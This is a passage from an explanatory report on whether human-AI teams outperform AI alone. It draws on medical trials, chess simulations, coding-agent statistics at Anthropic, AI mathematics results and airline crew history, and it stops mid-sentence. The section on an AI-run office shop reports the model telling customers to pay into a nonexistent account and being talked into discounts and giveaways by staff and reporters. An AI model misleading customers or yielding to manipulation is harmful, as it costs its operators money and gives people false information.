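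In the skin trial, the AI answered 644 of 736 questions correctly. The doctors ended up right on 31 of the 92 questions it got wrong, but wrong on 67 that it got right. In the error model's terms, they caught 34% of the AI's errors and spoiled 10% of its right answers. At that catch rate, the break-even point for spoiled answers was just under 5%.

These doctors did know things that the AI didn't. Their first answers were right on 48 of the AI's 92 errors. Someone who always knew whether to trust the doctor's first answer or the AI's would have scored 94%, against 88% for the AI alone. Nobody could capture all of that gain in practice, because some of the 48 were presumably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and nobody can tell in advance which guesses will be lucky. Changing the AI's underlying model was an easier way to close the gap. The same system running on GPT-5 scored 93%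 on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew these.

Citations made the doctors more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched 34% of the time if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, and 77% of the time if one did. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their answer 92% of the time without a seemingly supportive citation, and 35% of the time with one. The last two figures come from only 48 decisions, but the drop is very large.

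Clinicians also reject good advice when the patients are real. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half of the officers had an AI that read their notes and raised a red alert when it judged something wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of the AI's advice safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in the rest. The panel thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

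Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the AI but was also consistent with no effect. With so few failures, even a useful improvement would have been hard to detect. The trial had no arm in which AI worked without clinicians, so it can't show what the officers added by ignoring bad advice.

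Radiologists had the same problem with an older kind of AI that reads chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight.

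### Training and a different division of work

If doctors lose accuracy by rejecting good advice, training might help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course on using AI. Those with AI then scored 71%, against 43% for those without. This is the largest gain in any of these trials, but the scores compare doctors with and without AI, so they don't show how much the course contributed. In the kidney trial, doctors who often used language models gained no more than those who never used them, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

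Changing the way doctors and AI worked together had a clearer effect. The two general-medicine trials used the same cases, and doctors without AI scored almost the same in both. Doctors gained 2 points when they could use GPT-4 as they liked, and 7 to 10 when they followed a set procedure. This gives some support to Kasparov's view that process matters, but the second trial changed several things at once, including the AI's instructions, so it is hard to say which change mattered.

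The improvement probably came from doctors following the AI more closely. Those who saw its opinion first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before consulting it. Judging by the transcripts, the AI's supposedly independent analysis in the second group leaned towards the doctor's answer, even though the AI had been told to ignore that answer. That would make it less useful for catching the doctor's mistakes. Improving the process in this way can bring a team up to the level of its AI, but can't take it beyond that level.

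The type of task matters too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

Like Moehring, Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI handle the cases where it is confident and giving doctors the rest. In those cases, doctors would see the AI's opinion only when they were unsure.

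The best evidence for synergy in diagnosis comes from pooling many opinions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several doctors and several AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports that the study covered more than 2,100 cases, 40,000 diagnoses and five models. The researchers attribute the result to doctors and models making different kinds of error, so each can make up for the other's. No single doctor could overrule everyone else, which avoids the main weakness of the teams in the trials.

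This is good evidence that doctors' opinions still contained information the models lacked, but asking several doctors about every case is expensive.

### Whether AI can replace a colleague

All of these trials pair an AI with one person, but many teams have several people and may lose some of them long before they lose the last. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested this at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, by randomly assigning 776 professionals (791 in the version published in 2026) to work on real product-development problems alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI.

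Individuals with AI did as well on this task as pairs without it. This is direct evidence that, with AI, a team of two can shed one person without its work getting worse.

Pairs with AI did little better on average than individuals with AI, though they produced more of the very best proposals. A company that launches only a few of its ideas could sensibly keep the second person, since it may care more about the best proposals than about the average, but one that wants a steady supply of decent proposals would get nearly twice as many by having people work alone with AI.

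Since the experiment had no arm in which AI wrote the proposals alone, it can't show whether the one remaining person was contributing.

### What a perfect chooser would have to know

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated chess teams to study how a team can tell which partner to trust on each move. One partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players, set to the level of a strong amateur. The other was Leela, which learned entirely by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" picked one of them.

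In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Each manager's team played 1,000 games against a weak version of the engine Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Player or manager | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Strong Stockfish as manager | 50% |
| Manager trained on game results | 54% |
| "Oracle" | 80% |

Choosing at random scored somewhere between the two members, so variety by itself didn't help. The strong Stockfish would have scored 94% playing its own moves, but as a manager it got only half the points, because it evaluated each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself. A sacrifice is a bad choice if Maia and Leela won't find the moves that justify it. The trained manager outscored Stockfish, even though it was given only the position, without the proposed moves, and had to learn from results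 which member did better in which positions.

The oracle needed far more information. At each disagreement it played out both moves, using the actual programs to generate the team's later moves and the opponent's replies, and chose the move that led to the better result. A perfect chooser would need to know how both partners will play for the rest of the game and how the opponent will reply, which nobody knows in a real game. The oracle continued each line with only the better team member, to simplify the process, so the true maximum may be above 80%.

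Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with successively stronger versions, and strengthened the opponent to match. The expert and the trained manager could both still beat Leela alone at the first step, but neither could at the next two. The oracle's results showed considerable room for synergy throughout, even though it rarely chose Maia's move. The weaker player's contribution apparently consisted of a few very valuable moves, which would explain why ordinary managers missed them.

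This fits the skin trial, where the doctors had answers that would have improved on the AI's, but nobody could reliably identify them. It suggests that a team's hybrid period can end while the weaker partner could still contribute. But the oracle's score exaggerates how much Maia could contribute. An oracle that can foresee the opponent's replies would probably also gain by picking between Leela's own top two moves, with no human-like partner. Some of the apparent room for synergy may come from that foresight and not from Maia.

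### What short experiments can't show

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, and people may do better with more practice, like the amateurs behind ZackS had with chess engines. A doctor who first uses an AI in a trial has had no such practice, so a short experiment may understate what an experienced person could add. It may also overstate a person's contribution, because participants know they are being watched and haven't spent five years approving an AI's answers and losing the ability to work without it. AutoAnalysis does not cover effects on learning, lasting skills or the performance of organisations, so it provides no evidence on either point.

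Experiments also fix the task and who does what. A company that finds its people are making the AI's answers worse can move them to other work, such as talking to patients or deciding which products to develop, but the experiment doesn't measure how useful they would be there.

AI also changes while studies await publication. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in late 2023 and published almost a year later. To find out when a hybrid period ends, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with new participants and each new generation of AI, including an AI-only arm each time. The two general-medicine trials come closest to this, but both used versions of GPT-4, so they show the effect of a new procedure and very little about the effect of a better model.

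Even an automatically updated meta-analysis could miss the change, because researchers tend to stop testing tasks that AI does almost perfectly and move on to harder ones, where people can still contribute. Average synergy could then stay about the same for years while people stopped contributing to one task after another.

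## How much of the work AI does in software, research and companies

Companies that use AI every day seldom have it do a whole job alone, so they can't tell whether their people improve on what it would do without them. They do publish figures on how much of the work it does. Some are very high, but they measure different things, and a person can still matter a great deal when AI does nearly all of the visible work.

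### Four measures of AI's share

People who discuss how much work AI does often run four measures together:

- Share of output is the part of the finished product that AI made, such as lines of code.
- Share of decisions is the part of the choices along the way that AI made.
- Share of spending is what a team pays for AI, as a percentage of what it pays for AI and wages combined.
- Time between interventions is how long the AI works before a person approves, corrects or redirects it.

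Suppose a clinic wants fewer missed appointments and pays a programmer $1,600 to spend two days building a reminder system with a coding agent, which costs $100. The agent writes 9,500 of the 10,000 lines of code and makes 85 of the 100 decisions that someone could list afterwards, such as which database to use. The programmer phones the clinic, learns that most of the patients who miss appointments are over 75 and rarely read email, and decides that the reminders should be phone calls.

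| Measure | Figure for the AI |
|---|---|
| Share of output | 95% of the code |
| Share of decisions | 85% |
| Share of spending | 6% |
| Time between interventions | About 10 minutes |

One decision in a hundred, how to send the reminders, determined whether the software was useful. If they had gone out by email, all 10,000 lines of code would still have worked, but about as many patients would have missed their appointments as before.

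That doesn't prove the clinic needed the programmer. An agent with access to the patients' records might have noticed their ages and chosen phone calls too. None of the four measures can replace the removal test, because they describe who did what, not what would have happened otherwise. They are useful for showing which jobs people have given up and which they still do.

### Code written by AI

By late January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that engineers at OpenAI had also stopped writing code themselves. Lopopolo's group at OpenAI had built a whole product this way.

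The figure for Anthropic as a whole is somewhat lower. The company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The company's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those also count scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude had written 80% of it, the remaining fifth would be 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. People would be writing more code by hand than they did before they had an agent, which is hard to believe when some of them have stopped writing code by hand. Anthropic's likelier explanation, given in a footnote, is that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the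 remainder includes files generated by other software. If engineers now write half as much by hand as in 2024, the human share of the code is about 6%.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company suspects is also too high.

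The extra code doesn't seem to be junk. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code, and engineers deleted or reverted the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But the timing of adoption wasn't random, so some adopters may have been about to speed up anyway. And if people read the agents' code less closely, they will find fewer reasons to revert it.

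### Who makes the decisions

The best data on decisions come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each as the user's or Claude's. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

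On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. When Claude also made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt.

Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew more about the subject. Novices' sessions ended in verified success (with evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or better. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success in 15% of cases and novices in 4%. These comparisons are between sessions of the same kind, value and month.

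Programming skill mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Much the same was true in freestyle chess, where chess skill mattered little once everyone had an engine.

The gap between experts and novices is not a reliable measure of how much experts add to Claude. Part of the gap may come from the method, because expertise and success were both rated from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Some of the experts' advantage may also be the kind a good client has, such as being able to explain exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce.

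Claude is also getting better at working from vague instructions. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded without correction on 76% of staff members' most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer decided that the crash was worth investigating and gave Claude some text and access to the computers, but did little else. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours.

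### How long agents run before someone steps in

People usually give an agent a small job and come back almost at once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest stretches grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

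These times are well below what the models could manage. Opus 4.5, a model from that period, could complete about half of a set of test tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The figures aren't directly comparable, because these times measure how long the agent runs, while the test measures how long a person would need. Running time can also fall as AI improves, so an agent that does a task in ten minutes instead of forty will look less independent on this measure even though it needs no more help.

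Counting interventions avoids that problem. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Outside the company, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in. Their most common reason for interrupting, in about a third of cases, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context, which looks like a real contribution. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

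When developers built Claude into their own software, 73% of the actions had a person in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where a person can't easily approve every step.

Anthropic has also sorted its users' requests by whether people collaborated with the AI or delegated the task to it. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports the first result, from February 2025, as 57% collaboration and 43% delegation. (Anthropic calls collaboration "augmentation", which here means a way of using AI, not a gain in performance.) In the September 2025 edition of the index, Anthropic found delegation in about half of the use of its chat service and in 77% of business use through software. These figures are more than a year old. The business figure is higher partly because companies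 that connect AI to their software usually want it to run without a conversation.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents at Anthropic spent about 80% of the elapsed time in staff members' Claude sessions waiting for someone to reply. Even so, the agents that employees directed worked six hours in August for every hour a person worked.

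Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. But a person can hold up an agent without contributing to the work, since an agent also has to wait for someone who approves everything unread. The waiting may not do much harm either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

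Hochstein, a software engineer, also highlights an estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in one week. Someone who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of it, so most of the output either goes unread or goes to another AI. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When the company tried this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that had caused past failures of the Claude website.

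People are left to choose which 9% to read, and the agents give them little help with that. One engineer complained that the agents ask for help as urgently with trivial problems as with serious ones. Employees have responded by building tools that sort the agents' requests and monitor their work. The share of Claude sessions used to manage agents in this way rose from 10% to 22% in a year. But sorting requests is fairly routine, and some engineers already have an agent that does it.

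### Amodei's forecast and Marmorstein's reply

Amodei made his remark about a "centaur phase" on a podcast in February 2026. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* (2026), he expected software to follow chess, where engines eventually did better without a person checking their moves. Axios took "very brief" to mean perhaps only a few years. In May the writer Richard Marmorstein replied that the centaur phase had hardly begun.

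Amodei's claim implies that, within a few years, AI with nobody directing it will produce better software than the best team of engineers and AI on the same budget. If the phase in which such teams lead has hardly begun, they should keep their lead for longer, and it might even grow for a while as people learn to direct agents.

Amodei's earlier forecasts were right about the direction but too early. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the share probably hadn't reached 90% even at Anthropic. After fourteen months, the company's own strict count was still "more than 80%", though that count misses some of Claude's code. Even if such forecasts are off by six months or a year, software's hybrid period would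 still be much shorter than chess's.

How long the hybrid period lasts in software depends largely on whether writing code and deciding what to build count as one field or two. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within a year. Amodei therefore looks right about writing code at the leading laboratories, where the hybrid period began around early 2025 and may already be ending.

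In the same document, Anthropic says that large gaps remain between Claude and people at choosing goals, such as what to build. Marmorstein's view fits this part of the work better, because agents have only recently become good enough at carrying out large projects that choosing the project is the main thing left to people. Nobody has published a test in which an agent sets a product's priorities by itself and competes with a team that includes people. Without such a test, ten months of data can't settle a disagreement about the next several years.

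### Mathematics and cryptography

AI produced some research in 2026 with very little human help. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

People had posed those problems, but choosing among them took less judgement than usual. A mathematician who can attempt only a few hard problems in a career has to guess well which ones can be solved, whereas OpenAI could try 4,000 and keep the 9% that led to progress. As attempts become easier to make, skill at choosing problems matters less.

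Checking the results was harder to automate. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify. That left roughly 400 papers for people to check by reading. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

Anthropic's work on the logic problem 3-SAT had a similar division of labour. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to a well-known conjecture, the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. Anthropic's algorithm takes 2^o(*n*) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than *n* and the conjecture is false. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

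Here too, people had posed the question many years earlier, and they did some of the explaining afterwards. OpenAI had released its own refutation of the conjecture with a computer-checked proof, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

An attack earlier in the year on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers, was closer to a joint effort. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers evidently accepted the result, since they withdrew the method the next day.

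The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Even if the researcher worked all 60 hours at $200 an hour, their time cost $12,000, so AI accounted for roughly 90% of the total, compared with 6% in the clinic example. AI spending on this scale changes the removal test, because a person who costs a tenth of the budget only has to improve the result slightly to be worth keeping.

People supplied more of the method in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. The rank of such a curve measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A computer can easily check these results by confirming that the list of solutions is long enough and that none of them follows from the others.

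It is uncertain whether the people in these joint projects were contributing members. Nobody tried Mythos Preview on HAWK without the researcher, so we can't rule out that the model would have found the attack alone. Another model from the same company produced the 3-SAT result less than three months later. The two problems are too different to compare directly, but a researcher's help in July is weak evidence that a model would still need it in December.

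### Research inside an AI company

In one comparison, Anthropic had people and AI agents work on a scored research problem, whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work.

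The agents used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per hour of work. Two researchers at $150 an hour would cost $12,000 for a 40-hour week, so the budgets were probably not very far apart. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Within those limits, AI alone did far better than people alone. The experiment didn't test a team of people and agents, so it doesn't show whether the two researchers could have improved on 97%, though they had little room to.

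Scores are rarer in everyday research, where someone has to keep deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make that decision, using 129 moments in its researchers' sessions when the person had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the person's step or the model's was better. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

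The person had done badly at these moments, so the result doesn't show that the model had become the better judge overall. On 127 other moments where the person's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the person would have made the better choice in about 58% of cases. The true mix is unknown, and so is the bias from having one Claude judge others. Still, people and models seem to have been good at different moments, which a hybrid period needs. To benefit from this, someone would have to recognise in advance which kind of moment it was, which was the hard part in the chess simulations and the medical trials.

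Outsiders can't yet check much of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic in autumn 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The evidence behind a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is mostly secret. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

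Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers regularly publish three figures: how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the developer divides its computing power. A fourth figure, spending on AI compared with wages, would help show when a developer starts to prefer more computing power over another researcher.

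### Businesses that AI runs

Few businesses run mainly by AI have published results. In the best-documented case, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves.

The AI lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth about $15, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Customers also talked it into discounts. A person who spent a few minutes a day on the accounts would have prevented most of these losses, so a human-AI team would easily have done better than the AI alone.

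Later in 2025 the shop did better with newer models and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. But reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in their newsroom and persuaded it to give its stock away. Those models are now more than a year old, so their failures are poor evidence of what current ones would do. The failures do show that running a shop differs from doing mathematics, because a shopkeeper deals with people who gain from misleading it and has no proof checker to verify that a deal is sound.

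Existing companies more often hand over part of their work. Axios quotes the investor Jason Calacanis, whose firm passed about 20% of its tasks to the agent software OpenClaw in 20 days. He gave no figures on how well the agents did those tasks or on what happened to the people who had done them before. Anthropic's employment study includes speculation about future one-person companies in which a founder directs swarms of agents and earns billions. Even such a company would have a human owner, because an AI can't legally own a company in most countries.

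### Whether the staff has shrunk

The same study gives staffing figures for Anthropic, a company that relies heavily on agents. Since early 2025, junior people have gone from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that Anthropic tripled in size and was hiring more technical staff than before. Readers could easily think the company had cut staff, because Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) gives the second pair of figures as a drop in "headcount". If Anthropic's technical departments also tripled, say from 100 people to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42, even as their share fell by a third.

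There is no sign here of mass dismissals, but AI does seem to have reduced hiring. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports an internal survey from April 2026. About a third of the managers of machine-learning teams, and a fifth of those of software teams, said they had hired fewer people than they would have without AI. The managers are best placed to judge this, but their answers depend on a guess about how many people they would otherwise have hired.

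Hiring fewer people has the same long-run effect on a team's size as dismissing staff, but it affects people differently. A dismissed employee loses a job and everyone can see it, while the loss from not hiring falls on applicants who will never know that the job might have existed. Layoff counts will therefore miss the early part of shedding in any company that is growing or whose staff leave often.

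Growth can also completely hide a drop in the number of people needed for a given amount of work. Anthropic has needed more people even though each of them produces more, so its experience is a poor guide to what a company with steady sales would do with the same tools.

Some of Anthropic's employees have moved to other work after AI took over their tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a design team that wrote short texts for the company's website, including greetings to users. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write them, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. The company tries to identify jobs at risk and find other positions for the people in them.

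Moves like these could keep hybrid teams going in the weaker sense, as long as people have other work to move to. The design team moved to writing instructions for AI, but AI can learn to do that too.

Hochstein notes that the number of engineers per product manager has been rising and is now 17. This is a little surprising, because if choosing what to build is the main work left to people, companies should want more product managers. Perhaps engineers who no longer write code are making more of the product decisions themselves, as Lopopolo's group did. Meetings for technical staff have also become longer or more frequent, by 16% in a year, which would fit that explanation.

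Bot Mutiny reports that the researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* questioned the report's motives and framing, at a time when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. A company that sells agents benefits if people think they can do the work of junior staff. That is a good reason to be careful with the productivity figures, which are hard to define and easy to inflate. The hiring shares are simpler to count, and a shortage of openings for young engineers isn't obviously good publicity.

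Managers at Anthropic now look for judgement and the ability to work alone more than for technical expertise, because agents can do the well-defined tasks that juniors used to get. Hochstein points out that senior engineers acquire their judgement by starting as juniors, so if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors. A single company can avoid the problem for years by hiring people other companies have trained. Nobody will need the missing juniors if AI learns to make senior engineers' decisions before those engineers retire. Otherwise, teams will lose people who could still have improved their work.

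## Older crews that lost members to machines: aircraft and driverless cars

Coding agents have done most of the programming at some companies for only about a year, which is too short to show whether teams eventually lose all their human members or only some. Airliner crews began losing members to machines around 1950, and robotaxis have carried passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020. The machines in the older cockpits weren't AI, but the crews are easy to count. Airliners still have two pilots, while robotaxis have no driver, although remote staff respond when a car requests help.

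### From five people in the cockpit to two

Airline crews grew before they shrank, according to a history by Nick Komons, historian at the US air safety regulator (FAA, 1981). Until 1931, US rules required only one pilot, and most airlines flew many routes with just one. Pan American added a mechanic in 1933 because parts of Latin America had few repair facilities. Crews on some international flights reached five during the Second World War.

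Machines then took over three of the five jobs:

| Role | What replaced it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Voice radio that the pilots could work themselves | Mostly by the end of the 1950s |
| Navigator | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation, which calculates position from the plane's own movements | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Automatic control of the engines, fuel and electrical systems, with displays that warn of faults | From the mid-1960s on short-haul jets and the 1980s on long-haul ones |

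The dates are approximate because older planes often kept their larger crews until airlines retired them.

On Pan American's flying boats of the late 1930s, the flight engineer could reach the engines and repair them in flight. By the late 1940s, the job was mostly to handle controls and watch dials for the pilots. On the Lockheed Constellation, the engineer looked after 395 of the 629 items that needed the crew's attention. Manufacturers later automated most of these duties and gave the rest back to the pilots.

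### How the third seat disappeared

Some crew members stayed in the cockpit long after they had stopped contributing. After a series of crashes in 1947, regulators required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. According to Komons, the lack of an engineer had caused none of the crashes, and the rule exempted the plane involved in most of them. American Airlines objected that an engineer would have nothing to do in its DC-6s, but the regulators replied that an extra pair of eyes was useful.

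When jets arrived, pilots and flight engineers belonged to rival unions that both claimed the third cockpit seat. American Airlines gave it to the engineers and then, to avoid a strike, added a third pilot as a fourth crew member with no real duties. Airlines needed nearly six years and a presidential commission to remove the extra person.

The second part of the FAA (1981) history describes how the agency dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to set crew sizes by how much work each cockpit required. It approved the DC-9 and then the Boeing 737 for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, insisted on three for new jets, and six airlines put a third pilot on their 737s. That pilot sat in a folding seat that an FAA inspector could claim without notice, so the airlines couldn't give that pilot any essential task.

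One airline removed the third pilot by offering the others higher pay and shorter hours. Another went through a 21-month strike. United received its first 737 in 1968 and, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, flew the type with three crew members until 1981, so a nominal member stayed for 13 years at one of the largest airlines in the world.

The argument was most intense over the DC-9 Super 80, a larger version of the earlier DC-9. ALPA accepted that two pilots were safe but maintained that three were safer, because the third could take over if another fell ill. Accidents were too rare for statistics to settle the question. Both sides also had money at stake. Komons cites an estimate that a third pilot cost $200,000 a year for each plane. If a plane made 1,500 flights a year with 100 passengers on each, that was only about $1.33 a passenger, but the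 total across a fleet was large.

The FAA approved the Super 80 for two pilots in August 1980. The pilots' union, ALPA, threatened a one-day national stoppage, which President Reagan averted by appointing the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981). The union agreed in advance to accept its verdict. In July 1981 the task force backed the FAA's decision and found that three forthcoming long-haul and medium-haul aircraft types could also fly safely with two pilots. United's pilots, who had led the opposition, gave up the third cockpit seat on the 737 a month later. Komons attributes this partly to the deregulation of US airlines, which put those that paid an unnecessary salary at a competitive disadvantage. Some airlines elsewhere held out a little longer. Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* describes two Australian carriers that ordered their new jets with three-seat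 cockpits.

### Why the number has stayed at two

European rules require two pilots on all passenger jets, and on other airliners with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights would need fewer pilots. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). A further step would be to have only one pilot for the whole flight.

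EASA commissioned a study of both ideas. After a survey, interviews and experiments in two flight simulators, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as flying with two pilots. They found three main problems:

- **Illness.** In one simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors aren't yet as reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
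- **Mistakes.** A lone pilot has nobody to check decisions. In one experiment the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the resting pilot came back.
- **Waking up.** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after sleep. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot has perhaps 15 seconds to wake, understand and put on a mask.

The pilot would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours.

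The study doesn't show that eMCO is dangerous. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the researchers couldn't test them. Only a few crews flew the simulator, and their performance showed no effect of sleepiness. But the burden of proof is on whoever wants to remove the pilot. Under EASA's standard, a second pilot stays if they make flying any safer, even if they cost more than the accidents they prevent. This is a much stricter test than the formal models' comparison of review costs and error costs.

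It would also be hard to meet that standard with flight records. Suppose that two-pilot crews have one fatal accident in ten million flights. To show with 95% confidence that lone pilots do no worse, an airline would need *N* flights without a fatal accident, where

$$(1-10^{-7})^N = 0.05, \qquad N \approx 30 \text{ million}$$

No regulator could allow 30 million flights as an experiment.

The union's old argument about backup is much stronger for the second pilot than it was for the third. Rutten and colleagues put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation among older pilots at around one in a million. If that is the chance per flight hour, and pilots fall ill independently, then in 100 million hours the number of flights left without a working pilot would be

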